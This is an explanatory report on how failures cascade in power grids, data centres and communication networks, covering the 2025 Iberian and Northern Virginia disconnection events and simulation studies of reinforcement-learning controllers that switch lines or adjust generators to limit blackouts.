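# AI control of power grids, data centres and communication networks where failures cascade

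## How local failures spread, and what a learned controller does

Power grids spread electricity over many lines, data centres spread computation over many servers, and communication networks spread messages over many links. This usually makes them reliable, because other components can cover for one that fails, but it also lets failures spread. A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each makes the next more likely. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph Improved by Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) describes cascades in power grids as runs of dependent outages that weaken the system step by step.

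Much of the control in these networks is already automated. Fixed automation, meaning software or devices that follow prewritten rules without a human, opens circuit breakers, restarts servers and reroutes traffic. Researchers and some operators now add learned controllers, which get their decision rules from data or simulated experience. Most of the controllers discussed here use reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Whether such a controller makes cascades smaller or larger depends on how cascades grow.

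### Load that shifts to what is left

Suppose three equal transmission lines feed a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). Each line has protection devices that disconnect it when a measured quantity passes a set limit. If each line carries 60 MW and one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each and the city keeps its supply. If each line carries 70 MW, the same failure leaves the other two with 105 MW each, so protection disconnects both and the city loses power. This happens even though no line was over its limit before the failure and protection worked correctly throughout. Disconnecting an overloaded line saves it from damage but shifts its load onto any lines still in service.

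Operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires the elements still in operation after a contingency to stay within the grid's security limits. It also distinguishes a normal state from an alert state, in which every quantity is within limits but some listed contingency would cause a breach that the available remedies could not fix. The example grid is in the normal state at 60 MW per line, but at 70 MW it is in the alert state unless the operators have a remedy available.

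The rule covers one loss at a time. If each line starts at 60 MW and one fails, a second failure would put all 180 MW on the last line, so the grid no longer meets the rule. It remains vulnerable to a second failure until operators move load elsewhere or cut some of it off.

Power in a real grid divides among the lines according to the physics of the whole network rather than evenly, so the next line to fail may be far from the first. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) describes a small model with one large city, five small nodes that send it power, and eight lines. Each line starts at 0.9 of its emergency limit. When one of the strong lines into the city fails, its power flows back along a weaker line, which then carries 3.6 times its limit and trips, cutting off one node. Three other weak lines pick up the difference, rise to 1.2 times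 their limits and trip, cutting off a second node. After one initial failure, the city has lost 30 per cent of its supply. If the lines had started below three quarters of their limits, the last three would have held.

*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) reports simulations in which large blackouts were smaller and less likely when overloaded lines tripped one by one instead of all at once. Each trip redistributes the power flows, which sometimes relieves a line that would otherwise have tripped next. A controller that acts between trips is meant to produce this kind of relief deliberately.

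### Work that piles up faster than it clears

Failures can also spread without any broken equipment. For example, an online service might be able to handle 1,000 requests a second and receive 800. A faulty update stalls it for half a minute, and requests queue up. The programs that sent them time out and send them again. If every failed request is tried three times in all, demand rises to 2,400 a second. The servers run at full capacity, but they are processing requests whose senders have already stopped waiting, so nearly every request still fails and the retries keep arriving. This can continue long after engineers have withdrawn the faulty update. While it does, the queue will shrink only if new requests fall below about 333 a second, less than half the original 800.

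Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its cause has gone. In their account, a trigger briefly overloads a system running in a vulnerable state, and a sustaining effect such as retries keeps it overloaded. Operators choose the vulnerable state because it is more efficient. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache in front of it that answers nine requests in ten, the pair can serve 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

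Huang and colleagues identified 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports, including four at each of the three largest cloud providers. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The outages lasted from 1.5 to about 73.5 hours, most often between 4 and 10, and in over 55 per cent of cases engineers had to cut load directly to recover. The companies wrote the reports, often with few details, so the figures are more reliable on how such failures behave than on how common they are.

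Cutting load may not be enough to end a failure. Huang and colleagues, using inside information, describe a load test at Twitter in which the success rate kept falling even after operators cut the load to more than 20 per cent below its pre-peak level. Long queues had filled the servers' memory, and clearing that memory slowed the work, which made the queues longer. Operators had to restart the servers to break this cycle.

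*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a toy model of a server that clears three requests per round. After a burst of eight requests, the queue drains. After a burst of ten, it never does, even if nobody sends anything new, because three retransmissions arrive each round to replace the three requests served. The paper also proves that metastability requires a feedback cycle in systems of the type it models. A cycle alone is not enough, since an ordinary queue contains one and still empties.

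In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that a cycle is dangerous when components that each stabilise themselves destabilise one another. For example, it is sensible for a client to retry a request and for a server to work through its whole queue, but together these behaviours can keep the system overloaded. In their simulation, with a capacity of 35 requests per step and a normal load of 30, a long enough surge leaves a backlog that grows without limit. Serving original requests ahead of retries can remove the failure. Such cycles can also cause oscillation, as in an incident they describe on a large gaming platform, where the number of active servers swung up and down.

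This matters for learned controllers because each one is another component with its own quantity to hold steady. A controller may do that well and still destabilise neighbouring components, which testing it in isolation would not reveal.

Failures can spread through communication networks in both ways. A cut cable pushes traffic onto the remaining paths, and devices that lose their connection tend to try to reconnect all at once.

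### Why averages hide the worst cases

Blackout sizes are heavy-tailed, which means that very large ones happen far more often than a bell curve would suggest. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) points to records of large North American blackouts that show this. Nesti and colleagues write the law as

P(S > x) ≈ C·x^(−α),

where S is the number of customers affected, C sets how frequent blackouts are overall, and α sets how quickly they thin out as they grow. In their simulations they take α = 1.37 for the sizes of cities, and they find that the figure for American blackouts is close to the one for American cities.

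At α = 1.37, blackouts above a given size are only about 23 times as common as blackouts above ten times that size. If sizes followed the power law exactly, the largest 1 per cent of blackouts would account for roughly 29 per cent of all the customers cut off. A controller that prevented all the others would reduce the number of blackouts by 99 per cent, but the number of customers cut off by only about 71 per cent. A test on a thousand simulated blackouts would include only about ten from the largest 1 per cent.

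Researchers disagree about why blackout sizes are heavy-tailed. Some think grids drift toward a critical level of loading as demand grows and operators reinforce whatever failed last. Nesti and colleagues think the explanation is simpler: city sizes are heavy-tailed, and cutting off a larger city causes a larger blackout. When they simulated the German grid at a moderate loading, nearly 98 per cent of blackouts came from a single disconnection, which fits their explanation better than one based on long chains of small losses. But the model had fewer than 600 nodes and a fixed set of cities, and it did not reproduce the heavy tail, so the question remains open. If they are right, better ways of shedding load would lower the tail's scale C without changing its exponent α. Blackouts of every size would become rarer, but very large ones would make up the same share of the total.

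There is less evidence for online services. Huang and colleagues collected 21 outages, which vary widely in length but are too few to fit a law to.

### How long there is to act

Protection is the fastest layer. NERC's *Incident Review* (2025) describes a series of faults on an American line in July 2024, each of which protection cleared in 42 to 66 milliseconds. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, oversees the reliability of the continent's high-voltage grid.) No human takes part in decisions that fast, and operators work in minutes. After a block of data centres dropped off its grid in July 2026, PJM, the transmission system operator for a large part of the eastern United States, took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits, where the standard allows 30.

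Line outages in a cascade fall somewhere between the two. They tend to come in batches, or generations, and Zhou and colleagues cite outage records in which the typical gap between generations is 10 to 20 minutes.

Online services overload faster than people respond. Retries can start within seconds, but operators at Twitter began cutting load about 35 minutes after the peak. A computer sending data over the internet detects congestion about one round trip later, often tens of milliseconds, while finding new routes around a failure can take seconds or minutes. A learned controller is most attractive where a person is too slow or faces too many options, and a simple written rule is too crude.

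### State, action, reward and policy

RL describes a control problem in four terms, which the grid controller of Zhou and colleagues illustrates. The *state* is what the controller observes, in this case whether each line is connected and how much power it carries as a share of its limit. In the three-line example at 70 MW, just after the first failure, the state would show one line out and two at 105 per cent. The *action* is either to disconnect one line on purpose or to do nothing. Disconnecting a healthy line redirects the flow, and a well-chosen cut can stop an overload from spreading.

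The *reward* is a score that the simulator returns after each action. Zhou and colleagues subtract about 1 for each line lost, 1 for each further generation of outages, a small penalty for intervening, and the fraction of demand cut off. The last deduction is at most 1 per generation, so cutting off every customer lowers the score about as much as losing one line. Designers set the controller's priorities through these deductions. The *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. Here, a neural network computes those probabilities.

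Zhou and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy.

Letting a controller learn from mistakes on a live grid would be too dangerous, so it is trained in a simulator. The difference between its performance there and in the real system is called the sim-to-real gap. Heavy tails also make training harder, because RL usually maximises the expected (average) reward and very few of the training examples come from the largest cascades.

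### From advice to autonomy

Operators can hand over control gradually. They can start cautiously with shadow mode, in which the controller runs on live data and the operator records its decisions without carrying them out. In advisory mode, the controller recommends actions and a human decides. Zhou and colleagues intend their controller for this use and suggest running a fast simulation of each proposed action to catch unintended effects. In autonomous mode, the controller acts without approval of each action, usually with a human watching.

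An operator who lets a learned controller act autonomously can add two safeguards. A runtime shield blocks or replaces a proposed action that breaks a rule or fails a quick simulation. A simpler, already trusted fallback controller takes over when the learned one fails or somebody switches it off. The operator can also limit autonomous action to a few pieces of equipment or a narrow range of settings.

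In shadow mode, the network never reacts to the controller's choices, so this mode cannot reveal a feedback loop between the two. Advisory mode reveals more, but it works only if a person has time to read the advice. Ten minutes between line outages may be enough, but 50 milliseconds is not, so advisory mode is not useful for controllers that handle the fastest tasks.

A controller reported to "work" may therefore save energy or keep voltages in range without anyone having checked what happens when a line or a server fails. To interpret such a report, it helps to know what the controller controlled, what its evaluators measured, and whether they measured cascades or only the quantity the designers set out to improve.

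## Mass automatic disconnection in Spain in 2025 and Virginia in 2024

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply, about 31,500 MW according to Digital Substation, in roughly 90 seconds. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid in Northern Virginia in less than 90 seconds. Investigators traced both events to fixed automation and human operation, and did not identify any role for learned controllers. In each case, many devices disconnected equipment to protect it, and the rest of the grid had to absorb the effects.

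### How Spain's voltage came to rise

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate the Iberian blackout. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report on 20 March 2026. Its press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

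Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that coils absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while capacitors produce it and raise the voltage. A transmission line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. Halving the current cuts the absorption to a quarter, so the voltage rises when a line carries less power. Reactive power is also hard to transmit over long distances, so the equipment that absorbs a surplus has to be nearby.

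Wind and solar plants were supplying about 70 per cent of Spain's generation that day, mostly from the south-west. Only ten conventional power stations were providing continuous voltage control, and few of them were in that region. One unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, brought in a replacement overnight but decided after security assessments in the morning that none was needed for the rest of the day. The operators' calculations showed that the grid met the N-1 rule.

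Half an hour before the blackout, power, frequency and voltage began to oscillate. The first oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08, was at 0.63 Hz and stayed within Iberia. Bialek attributes it to the controls of a single renewable plant. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe at 0.21 Hz, a pattern operators already knew.

The Spanish and French operators followed a common protocol to damp the swings, and it worked. However, most of the measures also raised the voltage:

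- Red Eléctrica reconnected ten transmission lines. This strengthened the network but spread the same power over more lines, so each absorbed less reactive power.
- The operators cut exports to France by reducing output in the south, which lightened the load on lines across Spain.
- Red Eléctrica switched off some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage was low during the swings.
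- The operators set the direct-current link to France to export a constant amount of power. This did not affect voltage directly, but the link went on exporting after Spain began to lose generation.

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages on the main 400 kV network had settled below 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe.

### From 12:32:00 to 12:33:29

Voltage then began to climb again. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the panel's reconstruction of the next minute. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, which also reduced the reactive power they absorbed. Smaller wind and solar plants cut another 208 MW or disconnected, for unknown reasons. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because overvoltage was tripping rooftop solar panels.

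At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection tripped a transformer near Granada and cut off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW of solar generation near Badajoz disconnected, followed within two seconds by 928 MW of wind and solar across five provinces. Each loss removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power and reduced the load on the lines that had carried their output. Both effects raised the voltage towards the trip settings of the remaining plants.

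At 12:33:19, Iberia began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. Frequency was falling, so automatic load shedding disconnected customers to reduce demand to match supply. The equipment worked as designed. But customers also absorb reactive power, and Bialek (2026) points out in the slides *Iberian blackout* that disconnecting them raised the voltage further and tripped more generators. The last alternating-current lines to France opened at 12:33:21, the direct-current link stopped at 12:33:24, and the blackout was complete five seconds later.

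Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, too briefly to register as a violation on the official scale of grid incidents, which has a 30-second threshold, according to the part of the final report reprinted in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The earlier oscillations did not register on the scale either.

### Which controls could respond

Spain had several ways to hold voltage down, but few of them reacted to voltage quickly and automatically.

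| Means of control | How it worked in Spain | On 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional generators | Automatic and continuous | Ten plants took part, and some absorbed less than required |
| Wind and solar plants | Fixed power factor | Absorption fell whenever output fell |
| Shunt reactors | Manual switching | About 58 per cent of capacity was in service at 12:32 |
| Transmission lines | Manual switching | Ten reconnected lines had raised the voltage |
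| Overvoltage protection | Automatic | Disconnected generators, which raised the voltage |
| Load shedding | Automatic, at low frequency | Disconnected customers, which raised the voltage |

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means their reactive power stayed in constant proportion to their output. For example, a plant set to absorb 20 units of reactive power for every 100 MW will absorb only 10 when its output falls to 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had for many years required these plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. Portugal did use the voltage-control capability of its plants.

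Operators could also control voltage by changing the winding ratio of transformers, which ENTSO-E lists among the manual actions. Bialek adds that transformers feeding local networks respond with deliberate delays to prevent needless wear.

The parties disagree about who was at fault. In June 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors and capacitors had worked correctly and that these static devices could not replace the dynamic control that some generators were obliged to provide. The panel found that several conventional generators had not provided enough of this control, though the rules set no standard for how fast they had to respond and no penalty if they failed. It also found that a substantial amount of reactor capacity had gone unused. Bialek puts more weight on a longer-term failure to adapt grid operation to renewables. Spain's competition regulator opened proceedings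 against both Red Eléctrica and power companies in April 2026. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe, although lack of inertia was a popular explanation at first.

### What a controller would have had to do

According to POWER Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. On the panel's timeline, a controller able to connect the idle reactors would have had about 57 seconds between the start of the final voltage rise and the Granada trip, and another 19 seconds before the Badajoz trip. That was too little time for manual switching but ample for an automatic controller. After the Badajoz trip, only a second or two remained.

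Such a controller would not have needed machine learning, since a written rule can switch a reactor, but choosing when to switch is harder. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within normal limits. A rule triggered only when the transmission voltage broke a limit would therefore have acted too late. The controller would have needed to respond to the speed of the rise and use accurate data on the voltage at which nearby plants would actually disconnect. It would also have had to balance voltage control against the damping of oscillations, since the operators had switched some reactors off with good reason only minutes earlier.

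Trip settings were difficult to know because many did not match the rules. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements. Some devices tripped without the short delay that lets a brief spike pass, or measured voltage away from the plant's grid connection. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* quotes the panel as saying that owners had no fault recordings for some trips, so the cause of those trips will probably stay unknown.

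Based on these findings, the panel recommends that generators respond to voltage wherever possible instead of holding a fixed power factor, and that Spain keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV, as the rest of Europe does. Grid operators should keep enough fast reactive power in reserve, set alarms for rapid voltage changes, and check that protection thresholds and delays at power plants suit the system. Small solar units should stay connected through short periods of high voltage. Load shedding should take account of local generation to avoid disconnecting solar panels along with customers, and emergency plans should cover fast voltage rises as well as falling frequency.

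POWER Magazine lists automatic control of the reactors as a recommendation, but Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports a weaker recommendation that operators analyse such situations and consider a common European approach. The recommendations are voluntary. Red Eléctrica says that Spain has already carried out many of them or is doing so.

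### Three dips in a minute

The Virginia event began when a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. The line had automatic reclosing, which re-energises a line after a fault in case the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another one. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* records six very brief faults in 82 seconds. During each, nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

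Data centres protect their computers from such dips with uninterruptible power supplies, which instantly switch the load to batteries. After a single short dip, a typical battery system returns the load to the grid within moments. Many sites also count the dips and, after a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, move to their backup supply until somebody reconnects them by hand. NERC (2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach. It makes sense for one site, because repeated dips may mean that a longer outage is coming.

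In Virginia in July 2024, the third voltage dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours. Utility equipment had disconnected none of it. Nobody had checked how the reclosing control, which was meant to restore a line, would work with the counters, which were meant to keep computers running.

The grid withstood the loss of demand. Frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle, and voltage peaked at 7 per cent above normal before operators removed capacitors to lower it. The loss still surprised them, because planners had prepared for losing large generators, not for losing so much demand at once.

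As far as NERC's review shows, the sites reacted to the same dips and not to one another, so this was closer to a common response than to a cascade. The same region did have a cascade on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure took another 230 kV line out of service, protection cleared the fault normally, and 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power. PJM reports that this raised the voltage, and that the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The cascade stopped after this second wave. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, nearly 4 per cent. Each loss of generators in Spain, like each loss of customers in Virginia, raised the voltage for those still connected.

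### How the rules have changed

Events of this size are no longer rare. Dominion, the local utility in Northern Virginia, lost about 1,500 MW in the same way on 17 February 2025. NERC counted two such losses above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services. NERC (2026) has also reviewed cryptocurrency mines that cut their load during ordinary faults.

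NERC issued an alert in September 2025 urging the industry to act, and on 4 May 2026 it moved to its "essential action" level, with seven steps that grid companies must take. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that large loads were dropping away or oscillating within seconds, which left operators almost no time to respond. The alert applies to grid companies, but data centres were not subject to NERC's standards. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards for data centres by the end of the year.

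The minimum load size in the drafts has risen. Savalia describes registration criteria that started at 20 MW of connected load, while *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) gives a threshold of 50 MW for the standards proposed by October. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal regulator in November.

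The requirement most relevant to the Virginian events is how deep and how long a voltage dip a data centre must ride through without disconnecting. PJM expects this to be set in 2027 rather than in this first phase. Texas has moved faster. Its regulator approved ride-through rules in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*), and they took effect on 1 August.

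### Why similar thresholds are dangerous

An individual data centre loses almost nothing by switching to batteries unnecessarily, but its computers could stop if it stays on a failing supply. Similarly, the owner of a solar plant loses a few minutes of output by disconnecting but risks damaging an inverter by staying connected. Both have reason to disconnect early, and neither bears the effect on the grid. Savalia adds that data-centre companies copied their electrical designs from campus to campus, which makes many sites disconnect at the same point.

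A simple model shows why the spacing of plants' disconnection settings matters. Suppose that every 100 MW lost raises the voltage by half a kilovolt, and that owners have spread their settings so that each further kilovolt trips another 100 MW. An initial loss of 100 MW then causes further losses of 50 MW, 25 MW and so on, and the total approaches 200 MW. If the settings are closer together, so that each kilovolt trips 300 MW, the same initial loss causes further losses of 150 MW, then 225 MW, and the losses keep growing until few plants remain.

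The outcome depends on the product

g = s·d,

where s is the voltage rise per megawatt lost and d is the number of megawatts set to trip per kilovolt. If g is below 1, an initial loss L grows to L/(1 − g) and stops. If g is above 1, it runs away. Real grids are less regular, since s differs from place to place and many devices also wait before they trip. But the model does show what the remedies are for. Local voltage control reduces s. Spreading out the settings reduces d, and raising them all means that the first losses may never occur.

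### Many copies of one learned controller

Copied controllers could create the same risk as copied settings. If a company trained one controller and installed it at 500 sites, every copy would respond to the same measurements with the same action, or with the same probabilities of each action. A neural network has no written threshold, but at some voltage its most likely action would change from staying connected to disconnecting, and that voltage would be the same at all 500 sites. A voltage dip that reached the sites at the same time could therefore make them disconnect together. This is an inference from fixed automation, as neither investigation tested a learned controller.

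Training could make the problem worse or better. In a simulator with a single site and a grid that does not react when the site disconnects, disconnecting early would seem to have almost no downside, as it does to a data-centre owner today. If the designers trained many copies together on a simulated grid that did react, and penalised them for the total load lost, the copies might learn to disconnect at different times or stay connected longer. They might not do so in a disturbance unlike those in training.

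A learned controller would also be harder to check. Grid planners can ask a data centre for its trip settings, as NERC now tells them to in its alert, and compare them with the reclosing times of nearby lines. For a neural network, they would have to work out the equivalent settings by testing it on many simulated disturbances, and repeat the tests after each update.

### Demand that falls on request

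Data centres can also lower their demand deliberately, by delaying or slowing non-urgent work. The federal regulator has told six grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large loads, including the terms for customers willing to cut back when asked. Savalia thinks these arrangements depend on solving the disconnection problem first, because a grid operator that has just lost 3,000 MW without warning has little reason to trust a data centre's offer to cut back.

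Emerald AI, an American company, tested software of this kind in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. It reported that a cluster of 256 graphics processors cut its power use by a quarter for three hours during high demand, while its jobs stayed within agreed performance limits. The cluster took about 15 minutes to reach the lower level, which is fast enough to help when supply is short on a hot afternoon but far too slow for a voltage dip. The trial did not test how the site would behave during a fault. It was also small, since 256 processors draw well under 1 MW, compared with the 2,970 MW that left PJM's grid in the first wave of July 2026.

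At a larger scale, restoring sites to full power would need as much care as reducing their power. NERC warns that large blocks of demand returning at the same time can disturb both voltage and the balance between supply and demand, so sites that respond to the same request would have to stagger their return.

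## Agents that switch off lines to stop simulated blackouts

Investigators found no learned controller at work in Spain or Virginia. Researchers have mostly used simulations to study whether such a controller can make a cascade smaller, and they have mostly looked at cascades of overloaded lines. In the most direct experiments, a reinforcement learning (RL) agent, the controller being trained, follows a cascade as it unfolds and is allowed to disconnect lines that are still working.

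### Why cutting a healthy line can help

Suppose two power stations supply a city. Station A produces 30 MW and station B produces 120 MW. Each has its own line to the city, and a third line joins the stations. If the three lines are electrically identical, two thirds of each station's power takes the direct line and one third flows through the other station. A's line to the city then carries 60 MW, B's carries 90 MW, and 30 MW flows from B to A.

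If A's line has a limit of 50 MW and B's a limit of 130 MW, A's line is overloaded. Once protection disconnects it, B's line has to carry all 150 MW and trips too, and the city loses its supply. An operator can prevent this by first disconnecting the line between the stations. A's line then carries 30 MW and B's carries 120 MW, both within their limits. The joining line was never overloaded, but it let some of B's power flow through A's line, which has the lower limit. Disconnecting it makes the grid more fragile, because losing either remaining line would now cut its station off from the city.

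Zhou and colleagues work through such a case on a standard test grid with five buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Two of the grid's eight lines have just failed. Because the researchers held generation and demand fixed, they could list every state the grid might reach and calculate the best action in each. Without intervention, the outages spread. The best policy immediately disconnects one more line, which stops the cascade.

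### An agent that starts by doing nothing

Larger grids have too many states to enumerate, so Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network on grids of 14 and 118 buses. In their simulator, an overloaded line trips with probability 2(ρ − 1), where ρ is the line's load divided by its limit, and always trips once ρ reaches 1.5. In the example above, A's line is at 1.2 times its limit, so it would have a 40 per cent chance of tripping in that round.

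In full, the agent's reward after each generation of outages is

R = −1 − α − 100(1 − e^(−0.01N)) − ΔL/L,

where the 1 applies only if the cascade continues, and α, a cost smaller than that of losing a line, only if the agent cuts one. N is the number of new line outages, and ΔL/L is the share of the remaining demand that the grid has just lost. A further penalty of 100 applies if the simulator cannot solve the power flow.

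The exponential term is close to N when few lines fail, but each extra line adds less to the penalty as N grows. Ten outages in one generation add 9.5, and fifty add about 39. The −1 for each generation favours stopping the cascade early. Zhou and colleagues compare two cascades that each put three lines out of service. The first takes out all three at once and then stops, which scores about −4. In the second, the agent cuts a line and two others fail in successive generations, which scores about −5.

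Standard training begins with a neural network that acts at random, and random cuts tend to make a stressed grid worse. Zhou and colleagues instead labelled a wide range of grid states "do nothing" and trained the network to copy those labels while keeping some probability on other actions. RL then started from this policy. They also removed impossible actions, such as cutting a line already out of service. On the 118-bus grid, training with these two changes converged faster than standard PPO.

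Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 simulated cascades for each grid, with varying demand, generation and initial outages. On the 118-bus grid, the agent clearly reduced the number of cascade generations and line outages, but load shedding fell only slightly. They attribute this to the reward, which gives little weight to demand. The agent most often did nothing, and the lines it switched off mostly came from a small set. An operator could therefore install remote switches on those lines alone.

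### Six agents on three grids

Sami, Biswas and Naeini (2026), in *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems via Graph Reinforcement Learning*, put more weight on demand and compared several kinds of agent. Their test grids had 39, 57 and 118 buses, with 46, 80 and 186 lines respectively. For each grid, they generated 500 cascades, each starting with two random line failures, then trained the agents on 400 and tested them on the other 100. After every outage, the agent could switch off one line or do nothing. If any lines were then overloaded, the most overloaded one tripped.

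Three agents used the standard algorithms PPO, A2C and DQN. PPO and A2C adjust the probabilities of actions directly, while DQN estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other three agents combined the same algorithms with a graph neural network, so that the calculation for each line could use the condition of neighbouring lines.

The comparison also included leaving the cascade alone, switching lines at random, and a written rule based on line outage distribution factors. These factors measure how much of a line's flow would move to other lines if that line were disconnected. After each failure or cut, the rule picked the line whose removal would disturb the others least.

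The table gives the mean number of lines lost, including those cut on purpose, with the worst of the 100 test cases in brackets.

| Policy | 39 buses | 57 buses | 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 19.2 (22) | 26.3 (30) | 102.3 (108) |
| Random switching | 24.0 (30) | 33.2 (42) | 128.9 (141) |
| Written rule | 25.6 (28) | 33.1 (38) | 152.8 (158) |
| DQN | 18.9 (23) | 25.9 (33) | 107.4 (115) |
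| Graph DQN | 18.9 (22) | 24.8 (30) | 105.9 (115) |
| A2C | 17.3 (20) | 22.1 (26) | 115.8 (122) |
| Graph A2C | 17.3 (21) | 21.1 (24) | 106.7 (111) |
| PPO | 18.9 (21) | 25.8 (31) | 104.4 (113) |
| Graph PPO | 16.2 (19) | 20.9 (26) | 87.4 (96) |

Graph PPO had the lowest mean on every grid. Compared with no action, it reduced cascade size by 15.7, 20.5 and 14.5 per cent, and load loss by 27.8, 24.5 and 4.8 per cent. Its worst cases were also milder than those without control.

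The other agents did less well. On the two smaller grids, DQN saved less than half a line on average, and its worst case was worse than with no action. On the 118-bus grid, five of the six agents made both the average and worst-case cascades larger. Three of them, DQN, Graph DQN and A2C, also increased the average load loss. Success on a small grid was a poor guide to success on a large one. A2C had been among the better agents on the smaller grids, but on the largest it lost 13 more lines than no action did.

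Every agent could have matched the no-action result by never cutting a line. The five that did worse had learned to cut lines when they should not have. Starting from a do-nothing policy, as Zhou and colleagues did, might have helped. A runtime shield that simulated each proposed cut and compared the result with taking no action might also have helped.

The written rule is a weak baseline because it kept cutting lines as the cascade went on, and each cut counted as a line lost. A stronger rule would calculate the flows after every possible cut and act only if one removed the overload. Sami and colleagues did not test such a rule, so their results cannot show how much of Graph PPO's advantage came from learning. The spreads they report also cover variation between test cases but not between repeated training runs, which can produce quite different agents.

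### How the reward sets the agent's priorities

Sami and colleagues penalise the share of total demand lost, and charge 1/M for each line that fails or that the agent cuts, where M is the number of lines in the grid. (The printed equation gives the demand term the opposite sign under the paper's own definitions, but the text describes it as a penalty.) They then add

0.075 × (fall in the number of overloaded lines)/M

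at each step, and a bonus of 0.5 when the cascade stops.

The bonus is meant to encourage the agent to end the cascade early, but it cannot, because the researchers do not discount later rewards and every cascade eventually stops. The agent therefore collects the same 0.5 however long that takes. The overload term also adds up to a fixed amount, because every overload present at the start has gone by the end. These terms may speed up learning by giving earlier feedback, but the agent's total score for a cascade depends only on the share of demand lost plus the share of lines lost.

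On the 118-bus grid, losing all demand is therefore penalised as heavily as losing all 186 lines, whereas Zhou and colleagues penalise it about as heavily as losing one line. Yet Graph PPO reduced load loss by only 4.8 per cent on that grid, so a low penalty for losing demand may not fully explain the small effect in Zhou's experiment. Cutting lines can also split a grid into islands, some without enough generation to supply their customers. The 118-bus grid broke into an average of 47 islands without control and 40 with Graph PPO.

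### Adjusting generators between shocks

An agent can also change the power flowing through lines instead of switching them off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (Meng, Xu and Zhu, 2025) simulates grids hit by several shocks in succession, such as an earthquake that takes out one line and an aftershock that takes out another. The agent sets each generator's output as a fraction of its capacity. Its reward penalises generation costs and lost load, and includes a large bonus for a "win". The bonus grows with the demand still supplied at the end.

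After 300 training episodes, Meng and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 more. It won 95.5 per cent of episodes on a 14-bus grid and 97.8 per cent on a 118-bus grid, compared with about 52 per cent for random settings. On each grid, a simple fixed setting came close. Running every generator at full output won 93.3 per cent on the small grid but only 8.4 per cent on the large one. Running them all at half output won 85.6 per cent on the small grid and 97.0 per cent on the large one.

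The margin on the 118-bus grid is eight wins per thousand, which could easily be due to chance. The agent's advantage was that it found a good setting on both grids, while neither fixed rule worked well on both. Meng and colleagues report that the agent chose similar actions most of the time because the states it observed differed too little, so it may have learned something close to a good fixed setting for each grid.

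### What the simulators leave out

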